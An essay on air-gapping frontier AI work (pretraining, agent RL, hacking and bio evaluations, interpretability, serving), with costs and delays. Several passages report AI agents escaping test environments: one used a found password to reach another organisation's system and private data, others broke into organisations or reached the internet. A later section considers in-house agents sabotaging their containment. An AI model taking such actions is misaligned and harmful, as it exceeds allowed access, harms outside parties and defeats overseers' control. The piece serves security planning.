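An air gap around pretraining fully protects the weights only until the company copies them to servers that customers can reach. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. An air gap could have protected the weights for those four months. If a company sells a model three weeks after finishing it, thieves can wait for the release and attack the servers.

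Weaker isolation than an air gap would be enough for pretraining if a network with one-way gateways and a strict limit on outgoing data withstood repeated attacks by government testers. It is already enough for a model no better than those anyone can download. A company that can't fit its training run on one site might also have to accept weaker isolation, unless engineers show that encrypted links between sites can withstand attacks by a state.

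RL for agents that browse the web is harder to classify. A stored copy of the web replaces most of the live connections, so most of the work can be done offline. But thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments, and I doubt they could maintain an air gap while doing so. Network isolation with a stored web, which OpenAI now uses, is probably the best choice for ordinary browsing tasks. Agents that practise attacking software need stricter isolation, for the same reasons as the hacking tests below.

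More escapes like the one on 20 September would be a reason to use an air gap for all of this training, especially if the monitoring missed them. If agents trained offline turned out to be much worse at using real websites, a laboratory could add a short final stage with access to a few approved sites, for models that had already passed their safety tests.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Tests of hacking ability meet all five conditions, so a laboratory should run them behind an air gap. The model is told to break into computer systems, the tasks are usually fixed in advance, and testers can copy the necessary tools in beforehand. Weaker isolation has also failed repeatedly.

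NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes Anthropic's cases from the same filing in more detail. The models' sessions on real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An early version of one model was working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Anthropic later suspended some of its hacking tests and paused its riskier RL environments.

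Similarly, Meta said a misconfiguration in a test by Irregular had let its model onto the internet, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An unplugged cable is easier to check than a setting, which can be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

The number of tests also matters, because a company that runs many of them needs a barrier that works nearly every time. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing in July that its models had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. Many of those runs probably had no way to reach the internet, so the rate for connected tests would be higher.

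The main drawback of testing behind an air gap is that testers have to guard another copy of the weights. If models did much worse offline than online with the same tools, a few online runs might be worth the risk, with a short list of permitted network destinations and a person watching who can stop the run at once.

Most tests of biological knowledge don't need an air gap. Testers typically ask a model questions, such as how to fix a failed step in growing a virus, and experts grade the answers. The danger is that someone might learn something harmful, which they could do just as easily behind an air gap. Limiting access and keeping good records are more useful. Testers could keep the most dangerous questions and answers on a single offline computer, which costs very little.

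However, an agent that can design genetic sequences with specialist software, order materials or control laboratory equipment can carry out work as well as answer questions, so testers should put it behind an air gap and give it simulated suppliers and equipment. A version of the model without its safeguards also needs stronger protection, because anyone who stole it would not have to remove them.

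### Studying the weights and serving customers

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, often by reading or altering its internal activity while it runs. They need the weights to do this, so Thiergart and colleagues put the work inside the Weight Enclaves. An air gap fits because the work doesn't require the live internet and, for a company's best unreleased model, the possible loss is as grave as in pretraining.

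The bigger problem is that the draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding in the enclaves, but an air gap does not require this ban. A laboratory could let a small group work interactively on a separate set of machines, with a second person present, no removable drives and a tight limit on outgoing data. This would increase the risk from a dishonest researcher but speed up safety research, which seems a good trade while nobody understands these models well.

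If results from freely downloadable models reliably held for the most capable ones, researchers could work on an ordinary network and would have less need to touch the sensitive weights. If the air gap slowed this research badly even with interactive access, weaker isolation might be safer overall, because it would help the company find dangerous behaviour sooner.

Serving customers requires a connection, unless the customer can run the model on its own isolated network, as Los Alamos does with o3. The draft SL5 network has no systems that the public can reach, so a company following the standard would serve its customers from servers outside that network. It can limit how fast data leaves those servers, use chips that keep the weights encrypted, and give few employees access. If a company thinks theft of a model would be catastrophic and can't secure the servers, it should not offer that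 model to the public.

### What an air gap costs

The most visible drawback is that people have to do sensitive work in particular rooms, not at home or on a train. The draft SL5 standard allows offices in cities, so research teams need not move to Iowa, which Steven Adler feared they would. It also allows a building to contain "Black Zones", areas with no network path to protected information, where staff could presumably use email and the web on a separate computer.

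Software also arrives more slowly. A developer who worked on an air-gapped network for about six years agreed that it was annoying but found it "doable", and thought there were many ways to make it more comfortable. That is one person's experience, and the developer was not training frontier models. Modern developers also depend on more outside services, including AI coding tools from several companies. A laboratory would need each supplier to agree to install its product inside the gap, and arranging this for ten products might take more effort than the products are worth.

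Security patches arrive late for the same reason. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports that Amodei considers this typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. Staff behind an air gap could repair the company's own code immediately, but would have to carry in every fix for outside software. Bringing in fixes weekly would limit crossings but leave known flaws open for up to a week.

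Recruitment may suffer, although nobody has measured by how much. Some good researchers will refuse background checks or a job they can't do from home. Others may prefer a careful employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and working under strict physical security is less attractive than most such practices.

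Outsiders would find it even harder than they do now to check what the company is doing. In autumn 2026, four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it was proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have not fully given evaluators the "employee-like access" they promised, because protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and awkward.

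An air gap caused neither problem, and evaluators can work inside one. But a company that builds an air gap to protect its research secrets will have another reason to withhold evidence, and it will probably admit fewer people, whose independence would then matter more. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators itself and letting them publish their conclusions even when the evidence stays secret.

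Safety research faces most of these problems at once. Many safety researchers work at universities and small non-profits, and would lose access to any model moved behind an air gap. Those inside the company would have to wait for software like everyone else. A laboratory should therefore give safety teams priority for software imports and for places in the secure rooms.

### Preparing early

The same developer suggests ways to prepare before anyone has to work behind an air gap. A company could lay the extra network cables now and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they visit for work and find a replacement for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also offer some employees a separate computer for social media to see whether they like it.

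The company could also try a more secure way to use the weights. A few engineers would test a first version, report whatever slowed them down, and go back to their usual methods while the security team improved it. Someone who wants to work from home might try a small secure office near their home.

The argument for starting early is that the company can still tolerate mistakes. If working from home causes a problem during a trial, the security team can keep allowing it while they look for a solution. In an emergency, they would have no time to look for one and would ban working from home.

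These suggestions would cost a company little, and most of them would be useful even if it never built an air gap. The record of websites seems especially valuable because it would show how much the work depends on live connections, which is mostly guesswork at present. A company could go further and have one small team work offline for a month, then compare its output with the month before.

### Would AI agents inside the gap help?

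A frontier laboratory can install its own best model behind the gap, which few other organisations can do. Staff could ask the model many of the questions they would otherwise look up online. Agents could also write software for the laboratory to use instead of importing it. Anthropic is already replacing some outside software with its own, and Mathur reports that Claude is speeding this up. Each program a laboratory replaces leaves it with fewer updates to carry across the gap and one less supplier to trust.

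Agents could also find and repair flaws in the isolated systems before a patch arrives from outside. They could inspect incoming software much faster than people can.

But the model may be what the gap is meant to contain. An agent that writes the network's software, repairs its flaws and inspects its imports would be well placed to sabotage it. Fewer outsiders will also have checked software written in-house for mistakes. And agents might increase the demand for imports, by running ten experiments in the time a person needs for one and requesting new data each time.

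Better AI could even make an air gap a greater competitive disadvantage. As outside tools improve, staff who can use only the tools behind the air gap fall further behind their competitors, unless their company's own model is about as good as anyone else's. This is less of a problem for the two or three leading laboratories than for the rest.

Agents should make slow imports and late patches much less of a problem, but they will do little for people who don't want to work in a secure office or for outsiders who want to see the evidence. A sensible compromise is to let an older, well-tested model do the maintenance and keep the newest one away from the software that contains it.

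### The price of delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The run should now start in January, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

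Tech Trenches correctly objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. But the blog concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Investors don't seem to have minded. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

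The delay may have had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

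Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a bigger effect if the company keeps it up while AI increasingly automates AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. All these estimates come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

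They do suggest that a company can stop one training run to improve its security without slowing its research much, but an air gap slows the work every day. A laboratory that worked 10% more slowly would need about 40 extra days to finish a year's research. That is close to the length of Anthropic's delay, but it would recur every year and affect all the laboratory's research. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome this, but a company in a race will not. That is a good reason to put only the most dangerous work behind the gap.

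Weak isolation also slows work, because an escape can lead a company to stop suddenly, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Such a stop can be expensive, as Los Alamos found in 2004. Disconnecting one set of hacking tests beforehand would almost certainly have cost OpenAI less than the July incident did.

For theft, the comparison depends on how much of its lead a company could lose. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of such a lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and only the lead mattered, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. Six weeks of ordinary security work might not achieve that against a determined state. But the delay also allows time for alignment work, and a stolen model could do harm whoever is ahead, for instance if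 the thieves removed its safeguards and published it.
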